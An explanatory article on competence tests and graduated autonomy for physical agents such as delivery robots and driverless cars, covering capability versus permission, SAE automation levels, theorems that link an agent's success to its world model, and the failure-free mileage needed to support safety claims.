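# Competence Tests and Graduated Autonomy for Agents in Physical Environments

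## Competence, environment models and authority

A competence test for an autonomous agent is a procedure with a pass criterion, meant to show that the agent can do a stated task well and safely enough to work with less supervision. An autonomous agent is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without a person deciding each one, such as a driverless taxi, a survey drone or a small wheeled robot that delivers parcels on a university campus. Graduated autonomy means letting such a machine act alone in stages. Each stage depends on evidence from the one before, and whoever gave the permission can still withdraw it. Tests are usually combined with stages, so that there is evidence for each increase in autonomy and a limit on the damage if that evidence turns out to be poor.

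Four properties of a machine matter to these decisions, and people often confuse them: how well it does the task, how accurately it predicts its surroundings, how much it does without help, and what it may do without asking.

Competence is the ability to do a stated task, under stated conditions, at a stated rate of success and safety. The robot in *Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* (2020), for example, was competent in corridors but not in the adjacent lab rooms. Nobody could test the claim "this robot can navigate" without knowing the conditions it covers.

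An environment model, also called a world model, is whatever in an agent lets it predict what will happen next, including the effects of its own actions. In mathematical treatments, it is a set of probabilities for what follows each action. It may be a map and some equations written by an engineer, or patterns spread through a neural network that nobody can easily read. A machine can have a good model and little competence, or the reverse.

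### The robot and the ramp

A delivery robot carries parcels between two buildings along a route that includes a short, steep ramp. The ramp is dry on four days in five and the wheels grip, but on the other days it is wet and the robot slides back down. The robot cannot sense whether the concrete is wet, and the wet days follow no pattern, so each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8.

Suppose that the robot's environment model cannot represent a wet ramp, so it predicts success with certainty. On Monday the ramp happens to be dry, and the robot crosses it and delivers the parcel. The prediction was correct that day, but the model is still wrong, and the robot would have driven up the ramp the same way in the rain.

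Another robot has the same wheels and a correct model, which gives it a 0.8 chance of success. One day the lift is out of order, the ramp is the only route, and the parcel holds medicine that someone needs that day, so trying the ramp is the robot's best choice. The ramp is wet and the robot slides back, failing even though its model was correct and its decision was sensible.

If the lift stayed out of service for a year, the two robots would have about the same record, four successes in five. Their models make a difference only when there is a choice. Say the lift works again and takes six minutes with no risk, while the ramp takes two minutes when all goes well and thirty when the robot slides and a porter has to fetch it. The ramp then takes 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 7.6 minutes on average. The robot with the correct model takes the lift, while the one with the wrong model takes the ramp every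 time because it predicts two minutes. To learn about a robot's model from its behaviour, a tester has to offer choices whose right answer depends on the model. Even then, a single choice proves little, since a robot that always takes lifts would also pass.

A robot can have a correct model of its environment and still have very little competence. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, simulated a robot crossing a 17 by 17 grid from one corner to the opposite one, in a hard and an easy version. The robot had perfect knowledge of the grid in both. In the hard version, it moved in its intended direction only 40% of the time, lost a point for moving towards a wall and gained two for reaching the goal. The best policy, computed from the true probabilities, was to stay near the start, because the distant reward did not outweigh the risk of collision in the narrow passages ahead.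 In the easy version, the robot moved as intended 90% of the time and distant rewards counted for more, and it reached the goal far more often.

### Autonomy and authority

How much a machine does without help is harder to pin down, because "autonomy" has several meanings. Goodrich and colleagues found that some writers use it for capability, and others for a relationship with people: who starts the machine's behaviour, who stops it and who may interrupt. Their own measure, which they call fulfilment, concerns the need for help. Take all the courses of events that a robot R can produce within a time limit, its behaviour potential BP(R), and the part of them that reaches the goal, its success potential SP(R). Then

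fulfilment = |SP(R)| / |BP(R)|

where the bars stand for the size of each set. A value of 1 means that the robot always succeeds unaided. A thermostat with a strong enough air conditioner scores 1, although it can do next to nothing. The ramp robot scores 0.8 if one weights each course of events by how often it happens, which is another way of putting the fact that it needs rescue one day in five.

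Authority is what people permit an agent to do without their approval. A campus manager can order the robot to radio for permission before every crossing, then lift the order the next morning, without changing the robot's wheels, model or success rate. The word "autonomous" often blurs the distinction between ability and authority. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for driving automation, avoids the word and reports that robotics researchers long used it for systems with the "ability and authority" to decide independently.

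Much of the recent writing that separates competence from authority concerns software agents, but the argument also applies to agents in physical environments. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) surveys agents that look after computer services. An agent that picks its own diagnostic queries becomes more capable, but if it can only read data, it still has no authority to change anything. A simple controller may be authorized to carry out one pre-approved repair without having any general ability to diagnose faults. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat the degree of autonomy as a design decision: a developer can make a capable agent stop regularly for feedback, and can let a weaker one act alone on simple, well-bounded tasks. Most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out,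 but a benchmark score does not measure how much a system involves its user.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turned the distinction into a procedure for the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate an agent's capability on a five-step scale, which sets a ceiling on its authority. They then choose a level of permission at or below that ceiling by judging whether the risk is acceptable, given what the agent could damage and who would answer for it. If even the lowest level carries too much risk, the developers must redesign the application. The company can later raise or lower the permission without reassessing capability. The risk depends a good deal on whether someone can undo the agent's actions. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's change to a software repository as reversible, and commands to an industrial chemical process as irreversible.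 The actions of mobile machines are mostly irreversible too, since they can injure people, as when a robot falls off a ramp onto a pedestrian.

### The operational domain

The conditions stated in a claim of competence are called the operational domain. These are the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an agent's makers designed it to work, or in which someone allows it to work. For vehicles, the usual term is operational design domain. One example in J3016 is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a lorry that collects parts from a seaport and takes them by one prescribed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

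Narrowing the domain can raise competence without any change to the machine. If the ramp robot works only on dry days, its success rate rises from 0.8 to 1, but it makes no deliveries one day in five. Someone or something else also has to check that the ramp is dry, because this robot cannot, and a limit that nobody can check gives little protection. SAE International expects more highly automated driving features to monitor and enforce their own limits, and recognises that conditions can change during a trip. For example, lane markings may fade for a stretch and then return, and the system has to determine whether it can continue. J3016 notes that a manufacturer may also set limits for business reasons, such as revenue or risk management, so they need not match the technology's capabilities exactly.

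### The SAE levels

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, the September 2026 revision of J3016, has the newest short descriptions. Level 0 has no automation. At Level 1 the system supports the driver with steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, while the driver supervises continually. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under defined conditions, but a person must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4 it drives under defined conditions and doesn't need a person to take over to keep the risk down. At Level 5 it drives in all conditions in which humans can. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car may offer Level 1 cruise control and Level 4 valet parking.

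A level describes how work is divided between person and machine, not how competent the machine is, although the numbers can be mistaken for grades. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do. According to the 2021 edition, no complete set of tests could conclusively verify a level. Poor performance does not change the level either. A Level 5 feature that meets a road it cannot handle remains Level 5, and a person who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is still responsible for taking over.

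A higher automation level does not mean a harder task. Driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on fixed tracks behind barriers, while a Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads needs much more ability. J3016 therefore treats the levels as names, not as a ranking, and the 2026 revision states that it is not a safety standard.

The levels do not record authority either. Companies often test automated cars with a safety driver, who watches the car from inside and takes over when needed. A Level 4 feature tested this way is still Level 4, even though it is not yet allowed to drive unsupervised. Zheng and colleagues object that SAE-style levels often merge capability and permission in one scale. That seems a fair criticism of how people borrow the levels, but less fair to J3016 itself, which classifies features by design intent and explicitly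 does not judge their performance. Such borrowing is widespread, though. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) found that buyers use the taxonomy to choose cars, and that its clarity does not match what its various audiences understand. It also concluded that it is far from easy to propose a clearly better scheme.

### The basic form of a staged grant

An autonomy level doesn't determine an agent's competence or authority, so widening that authority requires another instrument. One such instrument is a staged grant, which specifies a stage, the evidence the agent must produce to leave it, the limits on the next stage, and the trigger for withdrawal. Promotion moves the agent to a stage with more authority, and demotion returns it to one with less.

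For the ramp robot, the opening stage might allow crossings only while an attendant walks alongside with a stop button. To advance, the robot must complete 190 of 200 crossings on days that the manager picks in advance, without regard to the weather. A robot with a success rate of 0.8 would complete about 160 on average, so it does not advance. Its makers then fit a moisture sensor and ask for a narrower domain. The robot passes a new trial in that domain, and the next stage lets it cross alone in daylight, at walking pace, when the sensor reads dry. If it slides even once with a dry reading, the attendant must accompany it again.

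Fixing the criterion beforehand guards against luck. The original robot has about a one in three chance of crossing five days in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and a manager who has just watched such a week may well feel ready to promote it. New tyres or new software can be reason enough to demote a robot, even without an accident, because the old evidence came from a machine that was different in the relevant respect.

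Authority can also be withdrawn at very different speeds. Where road authorities issue permits in stages, a regulator may take days or weeks to suspend one. Runtime assurance acts while the machine is moving. A trusted monitor hands control to a simpler, verified controller when the main one nears a safety limit.

Autonomy can be staged by action and situation instead of being granted to the whole machine at once. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) gives a robot an "autonomy profile", written κ(s, a), which lists the levels of autonomy it may use for action a in situation s. The robot's planner looks for the best plan that uses only the listed levels. For example, a robot could be allowed to cross a car park alone but have to ask a person at the ramp. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) adds a way for the robot to try new levels with a human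 authority present and learn from that person's feedback. In simulations of a campus delivery robot and a self-driving car, the system soon worked at the level that matched its competence in almost all situations. The paper also proves that such a system eventually reaches that level, given standard assumptions about convergence. These results are encouraging, but they leave open how many mistakes a real robot would make while learning, and simulated people probably give more consistent feedback than tired real ones.

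### Kinds of evidence

Everything in a staged grant turns on the evidence for promotion, and that evidence comes in several kinds, which answer different questions.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Mathematical results | If an agent succeeds at many different goals, what must its environment model contain? |
| Statistics of failure | How low a failure rate does a given amount of operation support? |
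| Experiments on environment models | Do the agent's predictions hold when someone changes its surroundings? |
| Examinations and trials | Can the agent do chosen tasks under known conditions? |
| Self-assessment (the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to succeed) and monitoring | Does a warning come before a failure, and early enough to act on? |
| Operating record | How often has the deployed system caused harm or needed help, in the domain where it works? |

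A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) for worldwide technical rules on automated driving systems, would require manufacturers to write one. It would also require them to run a safety management system, to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and to keep monitoring and reporting after the vehicles are in use.

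## What success proves about an agent's environment model

A robot's choice between the six-minute lift and the ramp gives a tester a little information about its environment model. The ramp is faster on average only if it works more than six times in seven, so if the robot chooses well and takes the lift, the ramp's success rate must be below about 0.857. Each choice yields one such inequality, and a tester who can offer many choices can estimate the rate closely. In 2025 and 2026, researchers developed this idea into a series of theorems showing that, under certain assumptions, an agent that succeeds at enough different multi-step goals must have an accurate model of its environment, whatever its internal design. The theorems are the best argument for inferring understanding from performance, but they still allow an agent to be ignorant of rare dangers, and few machines outside a simulation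 meet the assumptions.

### Whether an agent needs a model at all

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, such as a thermostat. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the proof shows much less than the title suggests. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that an agent which minimises the entropy of its environment (roughly, its unpredictability) must follow a deterministic policy, a fixed rule for choosing actions. Conant and Ashby then interpret this rule as the model. But the rule may prescribe the same action in every state. For example, a campus robot that always takes the lift has a "model" in this sense, but the model can't be used to predict anything.

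The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite position in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). He argued that the world is its own best model, and that a machine can behave intelligently by sensing and reacting in a continuous loop, without any explicit representation of its surroundings. Later agents learned many tasks without an explicit model, which gave his view considerable support. If he is right, a competent robot may have no environment model for a tester to examine.

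Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) point out in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that when Brooks argued against explicit representations, he meant ones that engineers design and install. His argument leaves open whether successful machines rely on implicit ones. The recent theorems concern models in a broader sense that covers both kinds.

### A theorem that links success to a model

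Richens and colleagues describe an environment as a finite set of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the transition probability P is the probability that this action leads to a given next state. For the ramp robot, driving up from the foot of the ramp leads to the top with P = 0.8. P̂ is a model's estimate of P, and the estimate's error must stay within a stated limit.

A goal is a condition that the agent must bring about now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, and several sequences can form an either-or goal. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The goal depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

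The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any agent could achieve. With δ = 0.1, a robot that has to climb the ramp once needs a success rate of only 0.72, because the best possible rate is 0.8. An agent can therefore have a low δ and still fail often on a hard task.

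Theorem 1 covers any agent that keeps to a failure rate δ at some depth n greater than 1. Its policy determines an estimate of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The limit tightens as the failure rate falls and the goals deepen. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have accurate estimates if it keeps to that rate on deep enough goals. The result holds however the agent was built or trained. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it or "knows" its environment in any deeper sense.

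### Reading probabilities from choices

The proof describes a way to question an agent. Suppose that the ramp robot attempts the ramp once a day, so that the attempts are independent, and that a tester gives it a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can flash its lights and then make 25 attempts of which at most k succeed, or it can sound its horn and then make 25 attempts of which more than k succeed. The robot's first action commits it to one alternative, so the tester can note that action and does not need to watch the attempts.

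When k is 0, more than k successes are almost certain, so a competent robot sounds its horn. When k is 25, it flashes its lights. It switches from horn to lights near the median number of successes, which is close to 25P. With P = 0.8, the chance of at most 19 successes is 0.38 and the chance of at most 20 is 0.58, so the best possible robot switches at k = 20. Dividing 20 by the 25 attempts gives 0.8, the true value of P.

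A robot with δ = 0.1 may pick the less likely alternative only if its chance is at least nine-tenths of the other's. Neither 0.38 against 0.62 nor 0.42 against 0.58 is that close, so this robot also switches at 20. A larger δ would let it switch earlier or later, making the estimate less precise. Each attempt counts as two sub-goals, one for driving from the foot of the ramp and one for the outcome, and the opening action adds another, so 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. For P = 0.8, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, Theorem 1 bounds the error at √(0.32/45), or about 0.084, so the estimate must fall between roughly 0.72 and 0.88. The recipe's actual error in this case is smaller than the bound.

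The agent has to do well only on these probing goals, about n for each transition, and not on every goal of depth n. The goals are still unwieldy, because writing out "at most 20 of 25 attempts succeed" in full means listing more than 33 million possible orders of success and failure. Cifuentes (2026) proved in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that goals with only two alternatives are enough, such as a run of successes or a run of failures. The best possible robot prefers seven successful crossings in a row (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21) to a single slide (0.2), but prefers a single slide to eight crossings (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). Those two choices already place P between 0.797 and 0.812.

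Richens and colleagues tried a similar simplification on simulated agents. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which an action had at most five possible outcomes, and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount. With goals of depth 50, the mean error of the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least trained agents and 0.034 for the most trained. Goals of depth 600 reduced these errors only slightly, to 0.155 and 0.031. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about its model. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, which suggests that a low average failure rate may be enough in practice.

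These agents were all built to use an explicit model, which each estimated from its wandering and then used to plan. The recipe had access only to the resulting choices, so the experiment fairly tests whether a tester can recover a model from behaviour. It gives no evidence that an agent built without a model acquires one. For that claim, the paper relies on its proof and on other researchers' studies of trained networks.

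### Immediate goals and single tasks

The argument depends on goals with several steps. Theorem 2 concerns an agent that perfectly pursues only immediate goals, which specify what the very next state must be. Nobody can infer anything about the transition probabilities from its choices. To prove this, Richens and colleagues consider an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so any pattern of choices fits any value of P from 0 to 1. Such an agent needs to know at most which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. Brooks's view still holds for agents of this kind, since they can act perfectly without a model.

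Most robots fall between the two theorems because they do one job that takes many steps. Harwood and colleagues calculated how much information such a machine's policy contains about its environment. They treat every possible environment as equally likely, then calculate how much an observer learns about the environment from knowing which policy is optimal. With N states and m actions, there are m^N deterministic policies without memory. Each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an equally likely one where another is. The optimal policy therefore contains exactly N log₂ m bits of information about the environment, for any reward that differs between states.

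For 20 states and 5 actions, an optimal policy contains about 46 bits of information about the environment, which has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. A perfect record at one job therefore determines very little of the model. The calculation covers only optimal policies, and Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a good but suboptimal policy contains.

### Certifying one transition at a time

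Theorem 1 assumes a single failure rate, δ, for all goals up to depth n. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proved that an imperfect agent cannot keep to any such rate as the depth grows without limit, at least if it is deterministic and has no memory. If an agent does 95% as well as the best possible one at a goal and must achieve that goal N times in a row, its relative success falls to 0.95^N, which is below 0.9 after three repetitions and below a half after fourteen. A small δ is therefore harder to maintain when n is large. If a robot's relative success fell by 5% with every added sub-goal, the tightest error bound Theorem 1 could give for the ramp would be about 0.22, reached near depth 20.

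Lu and colleagues certify single transitions rather than guarantee a model of the whole environment. The tester fixes a number of attempts n and a tolerated failure rate δ below 0.5. For each r from 0 to n − 1, the agent chooses between a goal with exactly r successes and one with exactly r + 1. The best possible agent chooses r + 1 when (r + 1)/(n + 1) is below P, the transition's probability, and r when it is above. These thresholds are spaced 1/(n + 1) apart, and each choice sets an upper or a lower limit on P after an allowance for δ.

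With 51 attempts and δ = 0.1, a robot with a correct model of the ramp switches at r = 41. Its choices imply that P is between 0.770 and 0.824. The algorithm checks that the true value, 0.8, lies in that range, then certifies the transition with an estimate of 41.5/52, or about 0.798. The other robot, whose model has no wet ramp, prefers 51 successes to 50, which would imply that P is above 0.97, so the check fails.

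For a certified transition, the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With n = 51 this gives about 0.032 for the ramp, against 0.084 from Theorem 1. The comparison is a little unfair, because n is the number of attempts in the proof behind the smaller figure but the number of sub-goals in Theorem 1. At the same depth, with 25 attempts, the certified error is at most about 0.044. The term with δP(1 − P) does not shrink as n grows, so beyond a depth of about 800 Theorem 1 gives the tighter limit for the ramp.

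The algorithm takes the true probability as an input, so the tester needs to know the answer before asking the question. Lu and colleagues suggest getting it from a simulator, logged data or separate measurements. Their Theorem 3.3 explains why choices alone will not do. Suppose that an agent falls short of the best possible performance by more than a fraction γ on some set of goals, where γ is larger than δ. Then there is a false model in which the same behaviour would count as good to within δ, and at least one of its transition probabilities is wrong by more than

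(γ − δ)M / ((2 − δ)n)

where M is the best achievable chance of success. The overconfident ramp robot is a simple case of the same problem. Always taking the ramp is the right policy in a world where the ramp works more than six times in seven, and a tester who took the robot's competence for granted would infer such a world. The guaranteed mismatch is small, only 0.0033 for γ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, M = 0.8 and n = 51. The theorem proves that the inference can go wrong, but not that it must go badly wrong.

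In simulations, Lu and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen transitions in an environment with 20 states. With δ = 0.1, the algorithm certified 46% of them at n = 25 and about 25% at n = 400. With δ = 0.01, it certified 26% and 3% at the same values of n. In a maze of 625 cells, they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but often got stuck in loops when its task was to write on the paper.

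One set of results is hard to reconcile with the theorem. In an environment based on Atari games, the mean error at δ = 0.01 rose from 0.028 to 0.053 as n went from 10 to 100, although the error at n = 100 should be below 0.02 for any probability. Perhaps those averages include uncertified transitions.

### Rare dangers

These theorems limit the absolute error, which is a poor guide to rare events. Suppose the ramp robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a pedestrian on each crossing. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1 as before, Theorem 1 limits the error to √(2 × 0.001 × 0.999 / 45), or about 0.0067, which is over six times the probability of a collision. A model that assigns the collision zero probability has an error of only 0.001, well within the limit.

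Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not need to learn some unlikely transitions if its failure rate is above zero or its goals have limited depth. Lowering the limit to 0.001 would require goals with a depth of about 2,200, each involving more than a thousand attempts. An agent can therefore pass every ordinary test of this kind without representing an event that would injure someone.

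Certification does not close the gap. For the same hazard with n = 51, it limits the error to about 0.012, a looser limit than Theorem 1 gives, because its resolution does not get finer as P shrinks. In the 20-state environment, Lu and colleagues tested only transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. The algorithm also needs the true probability, which for a rare hazard the tester usually doesn't know and can estimate only from a great deal of operation.

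### How far the assumptions reach

Cifuentes removed two of the assumptions in Theorem 1. An agent that randomises its choices must still have a model, provided δ is below one half. At one half, an agent that knows nothing could toss a coin over every either-or goal and still do at least half as well as the best agent. The guarantee is looser than Theorem 1's. For the ramp with 25 attempts and δ = 0.1, it limits the error to about 0.16 instead of 0.084.

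The other extension covers agents that observe their surroundings only partly, and it holds even for a robot that cannot see at all. Cifuentes attributes this surprising result to the goals having no time limit. A robot that moves at random will sooner or later reach the foot of the ramp as many times as the goal requires, so only its opening choice requires knowledge. The goals also refer to the true state of the world, so the robot can achieve one without detecting that it has. If the goals referred to what the robot observes, and every place looked the same to it, an optimal robot would need no model. The result might also be false if the robot were penalized for taking too long. Delivery robots have batteries and deadlines, so the extension is less useful for them than its title suggests.

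Hidden conditions can also mislead a tester. Suppose the ramp robot makes its 25 attempts on a single day. The ramp is then dry for all of them or wet for all of them, so the robot has a 0.8 probability of succeeding every time and a 0.2 probability of failing every time. A robot with a perfect model of this will choose "more than k successes" for every k up to 24, and the recipe will return an estimate of 1. The tester would wrongly conclude that the robot expects never to slide, because the list of states leaves out whether the ramp is wet.

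In practice, few machines accept such goals. The theorems assume an agent that will take any formal instruction, including one to fail at most 20 times out of 25, but a lane-keeping system cannot be given a new task. The tester also has to establish δ by comparing the agent's performance with the best possible, which for these goals depends on the probabilities in question. The theorems are therefore more useful for showing what a competent agent must have than for testing a machine of unknown competence.

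Richens and colleagues show that the recipe's questions can also recover an agent's own model, accurate or not, and that this requires only that the agent act consistently with that model. A tester could use this to learn that a robot predicts it is certain to succeed on the ramp, then compare the prediction with the porter's record of rescues.

Theorem 1 also assumes that the environment never changes. Richens and colleagues contrast it with a 2024 theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt, which covers agents that adapt to changed surroundings and therefore need more knowledge. In a fixed environment, an agent can be optimal for every goal without distinguishing cause from effect among things that occur together. Suppose a porter puts out a warning sign whenever the ramp is wet. A robot can use the sign to predict when it will slide, but its predictions will fail if the porter forgets the sign.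 To find out whether a robot's predictions depend on the water or the sign, a tester has to change one and leave the other alone.

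## How much failure-free operation a safety claim needs

A one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a pedestrian is too small to detect from the ramp robot's choices, so a tester has to look for it in operation. Many crossings without a collision are evidence that collisions are rare, and the tester can calculate an upper limit on how common they could still be. This takes a few thousand crossings for the ramp robot, but hundreds of millions of miles for deaths on the road. For some aircraft software, the test would last longer than recorded history. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to add other evidence or to make dangerous situations happen more often during a test.

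### The rule of three

Suppose that a machine fails with the same probability p on every trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of N trials without a failure is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and −ln(0.05) is 2.996. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. To show that the ramp robot hits a pedestrian on fewer than one crossing in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 crossings without a collision, or 300 days at ten crossings a day.

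The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above 3/N, the robot would complete N trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the robot is safe, which also depends on how likely the robot was to be safe before the test.

A robot can be safer than required and still fail under this rule. One that averages one collision in 3,000 crossings, a third of the allowed rate, has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 crossings without a collision. To have a 90% chance of passing, a robot must average less than one collision in about 28,000 crossings. A tester can decide in advance to allow one collision, but then needs about 4,750 crossings to support the same claim.

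### 50,000 and 500,000 miles

For a car, each mile can count as a trial. After 50,000 miles without a crash, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate is 6 crashes per 100,000 miles. After 500,000 miles without a crash, it is 6 per million miles. California uses both mileages as thresholds in its permit rules but does not require those miles to be crash-free, so reaching a threshold does not by itself establish the corresponding limit.

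The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates in its *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) that there were 6.18 million police-reported crashes in 3.294 trillion miles of driving. Of these crashes, 36,297 were fatal. That is 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles and 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, though, and a test fleet counts every crash that one of its own cars is in, so it is fairer to compare the fleet with the number of vehicles in crashes. The National Safety Council (NSC), an American non-profit organisation, cites NHTSA figures of 10.9 million vehicles in police-reported crashes, or about 3.3 per million miles, and 55,620 in fatal crashes, or about 1.7 per 100 million miles.

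After 50,000 clean miles, the upper limit on the crash rate is still 18 times the human rate for police-reported crashes and about 3,600 times the human rate for fatal ones. After 500,000 miles, it is 1.8 times and about 360 times. A car that crashes as often as the average human-driven vehicle has an 85% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a police-reported crash, and a car that crashes three times as often has a 61% chance. A 50,000-mile record can therefore reveal a very bad driver, but it is little help in distinguishing a good driver from a mediocre one. Lowering the limit to the human rate takes about 900,000 clean miles for police-reported crashes and nearly 180 million for fatal ones.

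### The RAND mileages

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND. Kalra and Paddock used 2013 failure rates for human drivers and assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, or about 22 million miles a year.

| What the test must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
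|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, after no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

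All the figures are for 95% confidence. The top row is the rule of three. The bottom row also requires an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement, and comes from

n = λ_A × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ_H − λ_A))²

where λ_H is the human rate, λ_A is the car's true rate, and the two numbers correspond to the 95% and the 80%. The mileage grows with the inverse square of the difference between the rates. If the car's death rate is only 5% below the human one, the test needs 215 billion miles.

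Kalra and Paddock chose assumptions that keep the mileages low. They treated the human rate as exactly known, although it is an estimate and changes over time. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The rate later rose, then fell from 1.19 in 2024 to 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, the 275 million miles would rise to about 303 million. Kalra and Paddock also counted deaths rather than fatal crashes, although several people may die in one crash and those deaths are not independent.

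*Driving to Safety* concludes that test driving alone cannot show, before a car goes on sale, that it kills fewer people than human drivers do. It recommends simulation, scenario tests and pilot programmes, with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Commercial driverless fleets now have far more than the 100 cars the paper assumed, so they can collect the necessary miles sooner, but they collect most of them after release.

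### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced the same problem earlier, with much stricter targets. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just meets the requirement has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

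Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

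Engineers had hoped to save time with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how a program improves as programmers fix its bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six successive measurements. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

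Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testing tends to reveal the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining bugs are rarer and fixing each one helps less. In the test of a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 time units after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. Testing had by then run for 22 times the estimated time in the first case and about 70 times in the second. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

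These arguments apply to claims that rest on observed failures alone. A flight computer may well meet its safety target even if no one can demonstrate this by testing. Littlewood and Strigini accept that other evidence, such as sound design and good engineering practice, can justify a stronger claim, but not one strong enough to reach the strictest targets.

### Adding evidence from before the test

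In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) combine earlier evidence with miles on the road. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. When a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify every detail of a prior. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the car meets its design goal". It then finds the prior that fits this statement but gives the least support to the safety claim.

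If the test has no failures, this worst prior allows only two rates. One is the design goal ε, with the assessor's stated confidence θ, and the other lies just above the claimed limit p. Solving for the number of failure-free trials that gives 95% confidence in the claim yields approximately

n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

where 19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05. Suppose that the ramp robot's makers aimed for one collision in 10,000 crossings and have to show fewer than one in 1,000. An assessor who was 90% confident in the goal beforehand needs about 830 clean crossings, against 3,000 under the rule of three. One who was only 10% confident needs about 5,700.

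Zhao and colleagues calculated how far a self-driving car must drive without a death to support a claim that its death rate equals that of human drivers. They assumed the engineering goal was one-hundredth of the human rate. With 90% prior confidence that the car meets that goal, the claim requires 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million, and with 10% confidence it requires 476 million.

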